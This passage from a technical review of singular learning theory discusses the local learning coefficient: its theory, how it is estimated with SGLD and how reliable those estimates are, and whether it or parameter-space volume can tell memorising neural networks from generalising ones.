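The posterior favours the simpler basin on small datasets, despite its higher loss, and shifts to the more accurate one as data accumulate. Researchers call this shift a phase transition because it is abrupt. If the two losses were exactly equal, the posterior would favour the basin with the lower LLC for all large $n$.

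Ordinary sharpness affects the free energy only through the bounded term. Making a basin 100 times as sharp in one non-degenerate direction makes it a tenth as wide, which adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to its free energy. In the example, that would move the crossing by about 260 examples.

### The generalisation error

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Let $G_n$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction. Watanabe proved that its expected value is

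$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest LLC among all the best parameters. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches the reason. The expected increase in free energy from one more example is the expected loss of the averaged prediction on that example. After subtracting the part that no model can avoid, what is left is $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$.

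With an LLC of 500 and 50,000 examples, the expected error is 0.01. For a regular model with a million parameters, it would be $d/2n = 10$, even though guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only about 2.3. The regular formula clearly cannot describe large image classifiers, and a low LLC shows how a model with far more parameters than examples could still predict well.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the prior is positive around the best parameters, and the loss is analytic. The model must either be able to represent the true distribution exactly or meet a weaker condition called relatively finite variance. This condition requires all the best parameters to give the same distribution and limits how much the excess loss varies between examples. The model must also stay fixed as $n$ goes to infinity.

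The result is about error on new data, whereas most sharpness studies tried to predict the generalisation gap. The gap depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, so two models with the same LLC can have different gaps. By the formulas in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), the expected gap for standard Bayesian learning is $2\nu/n$. This equals the variance of an example's log-probability under the posterior, averaged over the training examples.

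### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Applying these results to an ordinary trained network requires several further assumptions. One is that a single network behaves like the Bayesian average. The closest quantity in the theory to a single trained network's error is the expected error of one network drawn at random from the posterior. This is about $(\lambda+\nu)/n$, so it depends on $\nu$ as well as the LLC.

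Another assumption is that SGD ends up where the posterior is concentrated. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that no rigorous argument supports this step. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD. Even approximating the posterior can change the result. According to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the common variational approximation, which treats groups of parameters as independent, has a different coefficient in front of $\log n$ in singular models.

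Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, provide some supporting evidence. They tend to learn a rough low-rank solution first and then add complexity in steps. Murfet regards this as the same order in which the Bayesian posterior moves, though nobody has proved that the two orders match for networks in general.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) offers a mechanism. Langevin dynamics moves the parameters downhill while adding noise of equal strength in every direction, and serves as a simplified model of SGD. In the example with loss $u^2v^4$, suppose the parameters start on the line $u=0$, where the LLC is 1/2. The noise keeps moving $u$ away from zero. The gradient pushes it back, but also pushes $v$ towards zero, where the valley is wider. Averaged over the noise, this produces a drift of about $-2/v$ along the line, which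 strengthens as $v$ approaches zero. Once the parameters reach the line $v=0$, where the LLC is 1/4, they stay on it.

Larsson extends the picture to any analytic loss, but has not proved that the dynamics converge to the limit described. The noise in real SGD also varies by direction. Larsson's method does not cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, which Larsson considers a case of particular interest and which Liu and colleagues found at the lowest possible pretraining loss. The result may not carry over to real SGD, since uneven label noise led SGD to sharper solutions in Xu and colleagues' linear networks. Earlier attempts to relate SGD to Bayesian sampling assumed quadratic minima, which, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out, neural networks do not have.

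Larsson's result also differs from the theory in the loss it uses. It uses the loss on a fixed training set, whereas the theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the population loss. A network that has memorised random labels sits at a minimum of the training loss but generally not of the population loss. Watanabe's theorem therefore does not cover the network that an auditor would most like to detect, and applying the LLC to it goes beyond the theory.

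The remaining conditions may not hold for real networks. ReLU networks do not have an analytic loss, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume relatively finite variance for real data.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. The theorem guarantees good predictions relative to the biases built into the model, and those biases may not suit the real world. Skalse does not object to the step from Bayesian learning to SGD, because the two behave similarly in experiments. Murfet, replying to the post, considered the gap between them larger than Skalse did.

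Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters,

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15},$$

which sees the single data point $(1,1)$. The simplest fit is $f(x)=1$, but Skalse argued that $f(x)=x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions leave it unchanged. The calculation does not bear this out. With enough varied data to fix all five coefficients, the loss behaves like a sum of five separate squares. Each adds 1/2, whether the right coefficient is 0 or 1, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 7 for the constant and 11 for $x^4$. This does favour $x^4$, but only through the $\log\log n$ term. With the single data point, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at every solution.

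Lau and colleagues accept the general point and give a cleaner example. Their model has one parameter, $w$, between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=1$ the squared error grows as $(1-w)^2$, so the identity has an LLC of 1/2. Near $w=0$ it grows as $w^{16}$, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. The theory applies to this model and favours the memorised noise, so a low LLC is not in itself evidence that a network has learned something simple.

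In reply, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer the second question, and that some popular accounts had given readers the impression that it did. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet maintained that the theory still makes progress by reducing the second question to why $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are low for neural networks on natural data.

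Other replies defended the connection with simplicity. Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory leaves out how parameters map to functions, since $\lambda$ depends on that map. Another commenter argued that if a smaller network could have generated the data, a larger one has spare units and therefore a lower LLC, so such data is easier for networks to learn. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. That seems right, but the assumption is at least specific to neural networks. Skalse also expects low LLCs and simple functions to go together in neural networks, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the theory explains this or has to assume it.

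### How much data is enough

Skalse also questioned the use of the infinite-data limit, because classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalises in that limit, and the puzzle is why networks generalise from relatively little data. Murfet considers the limit's usefulness an empirical question, and reports that the free-energy formula has worked surprisingly well at small $n$ in toy models. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses the objection by developing a version of the theory for finite samples, but its results still concern distributions over parameters rather than single trained networks.

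*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay sympathetic to the experimental work, makes a more technical form of the objection. It argues that the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula may grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that exact degeneracy is fragile. For example, the loss $w^4+10^{-6}w^2$ has an exact LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But that term takes over only when the excess loss is around $10^{-12}$, which corresponds to about a trillion examples. With any realistic dataset, the volume shrinks as if the LLC were 1/4.

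The essay gives two cases where it expects the exact theory to fail. The first is networks that learn modular addition with squared error. A separate analysis found that the leading part of their free energy comes from the combined effect of many neurons, not from any one singular point. The resulting coefficient is irrational, whereas an LLC must be rational. The second case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's components are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, the components' sizes tend to fall off gradually, and treating the small ones as zero predicts the wrong dependence on the amount of data.

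Measurements of loss around a trained network can still be useful in these cases. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling nearby parameters at a finite scale, so in the $w^4+10^{-6}w^2$ example they would normally get a value near 1/4. This value is the relevant one for a real dataset, but it is not the invariant in Watanabe's theorems. The essay recommends treating such estimates as a physical quantity, like heat capacity, that can be informative even where the singular theory does not apply.

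## Estimating the LLC and how far the estimates can be trusted

The exact LLC is known for only a few kinds of model, so nearly every published LLC of a neural network is an estimate. Lau and colleagues introduced the standard estimator, which samples parameters near the trained ones and measures how much the training loss rises on average.

### The estimator

Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters and $L_n$ the average loss on $n$ training examples. Give each nearby parameter setting $w$ the weight $e^{-n\beta(L_n(w)-L_n(w^*))}$, where $\beta$ is a positive number called the inverse temperature. With $\beta=1$, this is the Bayesian weighting behind the free-energy formula. A smaller $\beta$ acts like a smaller dataset, so the total weight $Z$ is roughly proportional to $(n\beta)^{-\lambda}$, and

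$$-\log Z \approx \lambda\log(n\beta) + \text{constant}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives $n$ times the weighted average of $L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)$ on the left and $\lambda/\beta$ on the right. Multiplying both by $\beta$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$ because Watanabe proved that this choice makes an estimator of this form unbiased in the limit of infinite data. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,621, so if sampling raises the average loss from 0.01 to 0.21, the estimate is about 924. Random variation in the training set adds a relative error on the order of $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\log n}$. With a million examples, that is about 27% for an LLC of 0.5 and 0.6% for an LLC of 1,000.

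If the loss is quadratic, every direction adds exactly 1/2 to the LLC estimate, because the sampler moves less in steeper directions, by just enough to offset the steepness. By contrast, the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise of a fixed size grows with the Hessian trace.

### The sampling procedure

Nobody can compute the weighted average exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient steps:

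$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each parameter. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$, which keeps the sampling local.

1. Compute $L_n(w^*)$ on the whole dataset and start the chain at $w^*$.
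2. Draw a batch, compute its loss and gradient, and store the loss.
3. Apply the update, then return to step 2, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
4. Discard the early part of the chain. Lau and colleagues usually discarded the first 90%.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.
6. Repeat with several independent chains to see how much the results vary.

Each step takes about as much compute as one step of ordinary training. Runs on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters each took less than 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. Storing the loss separately for every example also gives a score for each one.

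| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | The chain does not settle, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge |
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | The chain moves far from $w^*$ | Random variation in the training set matters more |
| Pull $\gamma$ | The chain may drift to a region of lower loss | The pull hides the shape of the loss, and the estimate is too low |
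| Chain length | The estimate is too low | Wasted computation |
| Number of chains | No check on random variation | Wasted computation |

### How the settings change the answer

The size of these effects is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. Once a chain with small steps has settled, a direction with curvature $h$ adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate, so directions with curvature well below $\gamma/n\beta$ hardly count. Take a network with ten Hessian eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.01, whose exact LLC is 500,005. With 50,000 examples, the estimate is about 489,000 for $\gamma=1$ and 158,000 for $\gamma=100$, and Lau and colleagues used both of these values of $\gamma$ in different experiments.

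Chain length matters just as much, because the steepest directions limit the step size and small steps explore the flat directions slowly. The chain diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $4/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, which is about $8.7\times10^{-6}$ in this example. With $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $\gamma=1$, the loss rise in the flat directions reaches only 13% of its final value after 3,000 steps and takes about 63,000 steps to reach 95%.

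Both errors, when extreme, turn the estimate into a measure of sharpness. With a very strong pull, the estimate approaches $n\beta\operatorname{tr}(H)/2\gamma$, and after a small number of steps $t$ it is about $n\beta\eta t\operatorname{tr}(H)/2$. Both values are proportional to the Hessian trace, so the estimate depends on how the network is parametrised, although the true LLC does not.

Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the chain and using only the flat part, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also compute the probability that an exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), would accept each step, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower value indicates numerical error and means the step size should be smaller, although their guide advises the opposite.

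### Deep linear networks

The main test of accuracy uses deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated 545 such networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the parameters that generated the data and at parameters found by SGD. Lau and colleagues report the relative errors only as graphs.

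Furman and Lau (2024) describe the same tests in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* and say that accuracy on non-linear networks will remain unknown until someone derives exact values for those networks. They also compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Using batches in SGLD therefore did no harm in this small network, but the agreement does not show that either estimate was right.

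In another test, they rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the LLC estimate stayed the same. They had to adjust each layer's step size by hand using the known rescaling factor, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. An auditor would not know this factor, so they would have to use a sampler that adapts its own step sizes.

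The deep linear test also has weaknesses. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the solutions, so it is only a lower bound for the randomly generated solutions that Lau and colleagues used. The degeneracy in these networks is mild, because their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. A deep linear network cannot reproduce the flatness of the loss $w^4$, which has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4.

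### The sampler benchmark

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) solved the first of these problems by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate solutions of a given network, and others were "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each parameter (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum. Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, with 100 test problems per setting.

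Every sampler had some step size at which its average error at special points was close to zero, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at that step size. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less, and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Their advantage was clear in networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters, but smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

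The errors also depended on the type of solution. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but underestimated the LLC at special ones. The adaptive samplers gave estimates that were clearly too high at generic points but much more accurate at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The momentum samplers did best overall in these small networks, but computing exact values for generic points takes too long in larger ones.

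"From Global to Local: A Scalable Benchmark for Local Posterior Sampling" recommends RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum for a model with $d$ parameters, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning. In a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown, RMSPropSGLD also gave consistent LLC curves for single attention heads over training, and plain SGLD did not.

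No theorem guarantees that these samplers work on such networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$. An earlier result shows that the full-dataset version of SGLD eventually diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Watanabe's theorem does not cover the procedure either, because the theorem requires sampling within a bounded region, whereas the pull only discourages distant parameters. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves the answer unchanged under suitable conditions, but have not proved it.

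### Exact values for small models

LLC estimates are less accurate for more degenerate models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the exact LLC of two-parameter models whose loss behaves like a polynomial. The paper applies it to small networks that use the same two-by-two weight matrix in every layer and raise each hidden value to a fixed power. The table compares exact values with SGLD estimates for networks that square their hidden values.

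| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the estimates are too low, and SGLD failed numerically for some of the networks with higher powers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one setting throughout, with five chains of 10,000 steps and a step size of $10^{-5}$, so better tuning might reduce the errors. At this setting, the noise alone moves each parameter by only about 0.3 over a chain, which may be too little to reach the edge of a very flat region.

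Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also underestimated the LLC. For two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width $r$, the theoretical LLC is $100r-0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates was $87.3r-0.43r^2$, about 13% lower.

For ordinary polynomials of degree $d$, which are regular models, the estimates fell below the expected $d/2$. This is probably because high powers of inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are tiny, so the loss is almost flat in the directions of their coefficients and the pull dominates. The experiment also used only 500 examples, which cannot determine more than 500 coefficients, while $d$ went up to about 1,000. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, because different polynomials might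 agree there. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the restriction does not change the true LLC.

Kurumadani's upper bounds cover larger models than the two-parameter algorithm does, but only networks with one hidden layer. The bounds match the known exact values when the network has one input, and can be too high when it has more. Comparing an estimate with an upper bound can also only show that the estimate is too high, whereas most of the errors in these small models were estimates that were too low.

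### ResNets and language models

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss was close to zero in most runs. Within each comparison they used the same SGLD settings and five random seeds, and they manually removed the few runs with negative or diverging estimates.

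It is unclear how much of this result is due to the LLC rather than to ordinary curvature. With chains of 3,000 steps and a step size of $2\times10^{-7}$, the quadratic calculation implies that only directions with curvature above roughly 0.4 had time to settle. Flatter directions would have contributed in proportion to their curvature, as they do to the Hessian trace. Learning rate, batch size and momentum are also the settings whose effects sharpness predicted best in Bisla and colleagues' study. Comparing the LLC estimates with the trace on the same networks would help to separate the two explanations.

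For a two-layer language model with 3.3 million parameters, the LLC estimates were a small fraction of the parameter count and varied little across ten training runs. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but sampling chains that stop too early can give the same wrong value every time.

### When the trained point is not a minimum

The estimator assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum. If training stopped early, the chain may reach parameters with a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. The estimator multiplies the change in average loss by $n\beta$, so with 50,000 examples a drop of 0.01 gives an estimate of −46. A stronger pull towards $w^*$ (a larger $\gamma$), a smaller step size or a shorter chain may remove the negative value, but each can also make the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and reducing the step size while lengthening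 the chain.

Furman and Lau needed LLC estimates throughout the training of deep linear networks, including before the parameters reached a minimum. They replaced the training labels with the network's own current outputs, which makes the current parameters a perfect solution. The estimates rose in steps as the network learned more components of its task. However, this version measures the geometry around the function the network currently computes and does not use the true labels.

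A related problem is that the estimator usually measures the loss on the same training examples that produced $w^*$, instead of the population loss. Lau and colleagues found no harm from this in deep linear networks, but they trained those networks on at least 100,000 examples with noiseless labels, so fitting the training data also meant learning the true function. If a network has memorised wrong labels, an estimate from the training loss measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep those labels. An estimate from held-out data could be negative, because moving away from $w^*$ may improve the predictions. Lau and colleagues used a validation set for their language model and training data elsewhere, so published estimates do not all measure the same thing.

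### Which comparisons survive

LLC estimates are most reliable for comparing networks with the same architecture and data, using the same loss, sampler and settings, when the difference is much larger than the variation between chains and training runs. Even then, the order of the estimates is more trustworthy than the size of the difference. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's small networks, the samplers exaggerated the differences but kept the order, because plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the more degenerate points and the adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones.

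Comparisons between architectures are much less reliable. In the table of two-parameter networks, the estimates are in the right order despite errors of up to 75%. But when Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also varied the power applied to the hidden values, the estimates ranked some pairs in the wrong order. The exact LLC is 0.188 for a two-layer network that cubes its hidden values and 0.150 for one that raises them to the fourth power, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093.

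Estimates for networks of very different sizes are also hard to compare, because larger networks usually need smaller steps and longer chains, which rules out identical settings. Comparing estimates from separate studies is unsafe when $\beta$, $\gamma$ or dataset size differs. An estimate of 1,000 does not show that a network uses 2,000 effective parameters, since a larger $\gamma$ or a shorter chain could have given a much lower estimate for the same network.

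## Whether the LLC separates memorising from generalising networks

A network that stores its answers one by one should need more precisely set parameters than a network that has learned a rule, so its LLC should be higher. Theory does not guarantee this, since Lau and colleagues give an example of a lookup table that memorises noise and has an LLC of only 1/16. Researchers have therefore tested the idea, mostly on modular addition, where they know the rule and can easily tell when a network has learned it. These tests give each network a single number, while other methods score individual examples.

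### Addition and random tables

An early test came out of a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. The experimenters trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained the same architecture on a table that gave each pair of numbers a random answer, the same in either order, so that the answer for one pair did not help to predict the answer for another.

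The LLC estimates grew linearly with $p$ for the networks that learned addition, and were within a factor of two of the theoretical value. The estimates for the random tables grew roughly with the square of the table's size. Up to size 25, they almost equalled the number of memorised answers, apart from a constant offset. The quadratic fit was worse for tables of up to size 40, which the networks could not fit as well.

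The LLC estimate clearly separates networks trained on a random table from networks trained on addition, but these are different tasks. A random table contains far more information than the rule for addition, so the result shows that the estimate rises with the amount a network has to learn. An auditor has the harder problem of telling whether a network memorised or generalised when the same training data could have led to either.

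A second experiment addressed that problem more directly by following single networks as they trained on addition modulo 53. The LLC estimate rose and fell with the validation loss, although the estimate used only training data. Many of the checkpoints were not at a minimum, so the experimenters allowed the sampler to move only at right angles to the gradient. They concluded that similar methods should be able to distinguish kinds of generalisation in industry-scale networks, which are far larger than a network trained on a task with only 2,809 possible inputs.

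Lakkapragada repeated the modular-addition experiment with 500 training runs and estimated the LLC before and after the transition in the 168 that grokked. The aim was to use the change in free energy to predict how long a network would take to go from memorising to generalising. There was a trend, but the fit was weak.

### Formulas for quadratic networks

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact LLCs for a network with one hidden layer, no biases, and hidden units that square their input. The network is trained with squared error to add two numbers modulo $p$. Each number is entered as a list of $p$ digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so each hidden unit has $2p$ input weights, along with $p$ output weights.

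Doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged. This removes one of the unit's $3p$ directions, and each of the others adds 1/2 to the LLC. If $K$ units are active and their contributions do not overlap, the LLC of a network that has learned addition is

$$\lambda_{\text{generalising}} = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

For the memorising stage, Cullen and colleagues assume, as is common for early training, that the hidden weights stay near their random starting values and only the output weights change much. Only $p$ directions per unit then affect the loss, so with $K$ units the LLC is at most $pK/2$. The table gives both values for $p=53$.

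| Hidden units | Memorising (at most) | Generalising, all units active | Generalising, a quarter active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,392 | 10,112 | 2,528 |
| 256 | 6,784 | 20,224 | 5,056 |
| 512 | 13,568 | 40,448 | 10,112 |

If all the units are active, the generalising network has the higher LLC, but the explanation of grokking requires it to have the lower one. The order can reverse only if the generalising solution uses fewer than about a third of the units. Even then, the formula may underestimate the LLC, because it ignores any unit whose output weights are zero. If such a unit has non-zero input weights, changing its output weights still changes the function, so it should add to the LLC.

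The memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, so it gives the LLC of a smaller model than the one in the other formula. Its proof also assumes that the memorising solution is correct on the full dataset, including the sums left out of training, which means that the solution generalises perfectly. The formulas therefore do not establish that memorising solutions have higher LLCs, and the evidence for this claim comes from the estimates.

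### Estimates during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained these networks on 40% of the sums modulo 53 and estimated the LLC at regular intervals. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, the estimate closely followed the validation loss and fell as the network began to generalise. They found similar curves for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. This supports the hackathon result and compares memorising and generalising stages of the same network on the same data.

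It is less certain that the exact LLC falls in the same way. Each sampling chain had 700 steps of size $10^{-4}$, with $n\beta = 30$ and a pull of $\gamma = 5$. As with the ResNet-18 estimates, the chains are too short for the flatter directions to settle (here, those with curvature below roughly 0.3), so the curve might largely reflect the Hessian trace. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace, and describe a fall in it as the same qualitative phenomenon that the LLC is meant to capture. Showing that the LLC adds something would require a case where the two measures disagree and the LLC is right.

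A higher learning rate lowered the peak of the LLC curve and reduced the severity of grokking, which Cullen and colleagues define as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over all epochs. They suggest that a high learning rate keeps training out of basins with a high LLC, but stress that this is an interpretation and not a derivation. Both effects have simpler explanations. A high learning rate prevents training from settling where the curvature is high, and larger steps may shorten the delay before the network generalises because the parameters move further in each epoch.

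### Why there is no fixed threshold

An auditor with only the finished network has no curve, so they would need to know what counts as a high LLC. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC estimate rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A wide network that has learned the rule can therefore have a higher LLC than a narrow one that has memorised its training data. The formulas also allow this. In the table, a generalising network with 512 units, a quarter of them active, has an LLC of 10,112, while a memorising network with 256 units has at most 6,784.

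Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network does not just learn the narrow network's solution and leave its extra units unused. If it did, they argue, the LLC would be the same at every width.

Dividing the LLC by the width would not give a general threshold either. The hackathon networks used a different activation function, and their estimates rose only slightly with size, even though the largest had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest. The relationship between the LLC and width therefore seems to vary with the architecture, the training method or the sampler settings, so an auditor would have to measure it on networks already known to generalise.

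The order can even reverse when the models have different architectures. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes an unpublished test on fitting sine waves. The memorising model was a wide ReLU network, and the generalising model was a linear regression on sine and cosine terms. The ReLU network had the lower LLC, which Lakkapragada attributes to its many degenerate directions. The regression is a regular model, so its LLC is half its number of parameters. The ReLU network's low LLC reflects its architecture more than what it has learned.

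LLC estimates also depend on the sampler settings. When Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network with different values of $\gamma$ and different step sizes, the results varied by orders of magnitude. A threshold that separated memorising from generalising networks in one study would therefore be useless in another that used different settings.

### Measuring the volume itself

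The LLC measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold falls, not how large that volume is. Two quadratic bowls with 1,000 parameters both have an LLC of 500, even if one is 100 times as steep as the other in every direction. But at any given loss threshold, the steeper bowl has a volume $10^{1000}$ times smaller. If memorising networks are in small basins, measuring the volume directly might identify them better than the LLC.

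Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a network's trained parameters in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They pick random directions and find how far they can move in each before the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions exceeds a set threshold. With $n$ parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$, where $r$ is the distance found in each direction. Because the divergence is measured from the network's own original predictions, the method needs inputs but no labels, and the network does not have to be at a minimum of the loss.

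The power $n$ makes this average very hard to estimate. With 1,000 parameters, a direction that allows twice the distance counts $2^{1000}$ times as much, so a few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple estimate was typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improved it by using information that the Adam optimiser already stores to sample flat directions more often, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The improved estimate is still more likely to be too low than too high.

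For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that random initialisation would produce a network with nearly the same predictions. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the true probability is much larger or the initial distribution is a very inefficient code for trained weights. In both cases, the estimate is a poor guide to how much the model has learned.

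Scherlis and Belrose report that overfitted networks that generalise badly have smaller volumes, as the theory predicts. They also find that the volume shrinks as a language model trains. An auditor would therefore have to separate the effect of overfitting from that of ordinary learning.

Unlike the LLC, the volume also depends on how the network is parametrised. Suppose one layer has 1,000 more weights than the next. Doubling all the weights in the first and halving those in the second leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but multiplies the ordinary volume by $2^{1000}$. The volume can even be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were blank in every image of their digits validation set, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value. They weight the volume by a Gaussian distribution, which makes it finite but still dependent on scale.

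### Good networks with small volumes

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the opposite relationship between volume and generalisation among networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits, on 10% of them and on 1%, and more training data gave higher test accuracy. They then examined all three networks in the loss landscape of the smallest dataset.

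All three networks are at minima of the loss landscape for the 1% sample, since each fits that sample. The network trained on just 1% of the digits generalises worst but has by far the largest volume. The better networks are at sharp minima with small volumes, which training on the small sample never reaches. On the landscape of the full dataset, only the network trained on all the digits is still at a minimum. More data can therefore lead training to a better solution without enlarging that solution's basin, because it removes the large basins of worse solutions.

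This fits the free-energy formula, which predicts a shift from simpler to more accurate basins as data accumulate. It also means that a small volume can indicate that a network has learned more. The finding that overfitted networks have smaller volumes may still hold among networks trained on similar amounts of data, but an auditor comparing networks trained on different amounts could easily mistake the better one for the memoriser.

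How well volume explains generalisation also seems to depend on the amount of data. If training mostly finds the solutions that occupy the most volume in parameter space, then choosing parameters at random until they fit the data should generalise about as well as gradient descent. Earlier experiments disagreed about this, but they used datasets of different sizes, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes in between. Using networks with binary weights, they estimated how many parameter settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based training usually generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the dataset grew. On small datasets, then, the training method affects generalisation in ways that volume does not explain.

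### Compressing language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. It used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. No one has compared LLC estimates with an independent measure of complexity in larger models.

Their main method of compression was quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a fixed number of values. The rounding divides parameter space into cells. If each cell has side $h$ and there are $d$ parameters, a cell has volume $h^d$. Setting this equal to the low-loss volume, which is roughly $\epsilon^\lambda$, gives

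$$\text{bits per parameter} \approx \log_2\frac1h = \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon .$$

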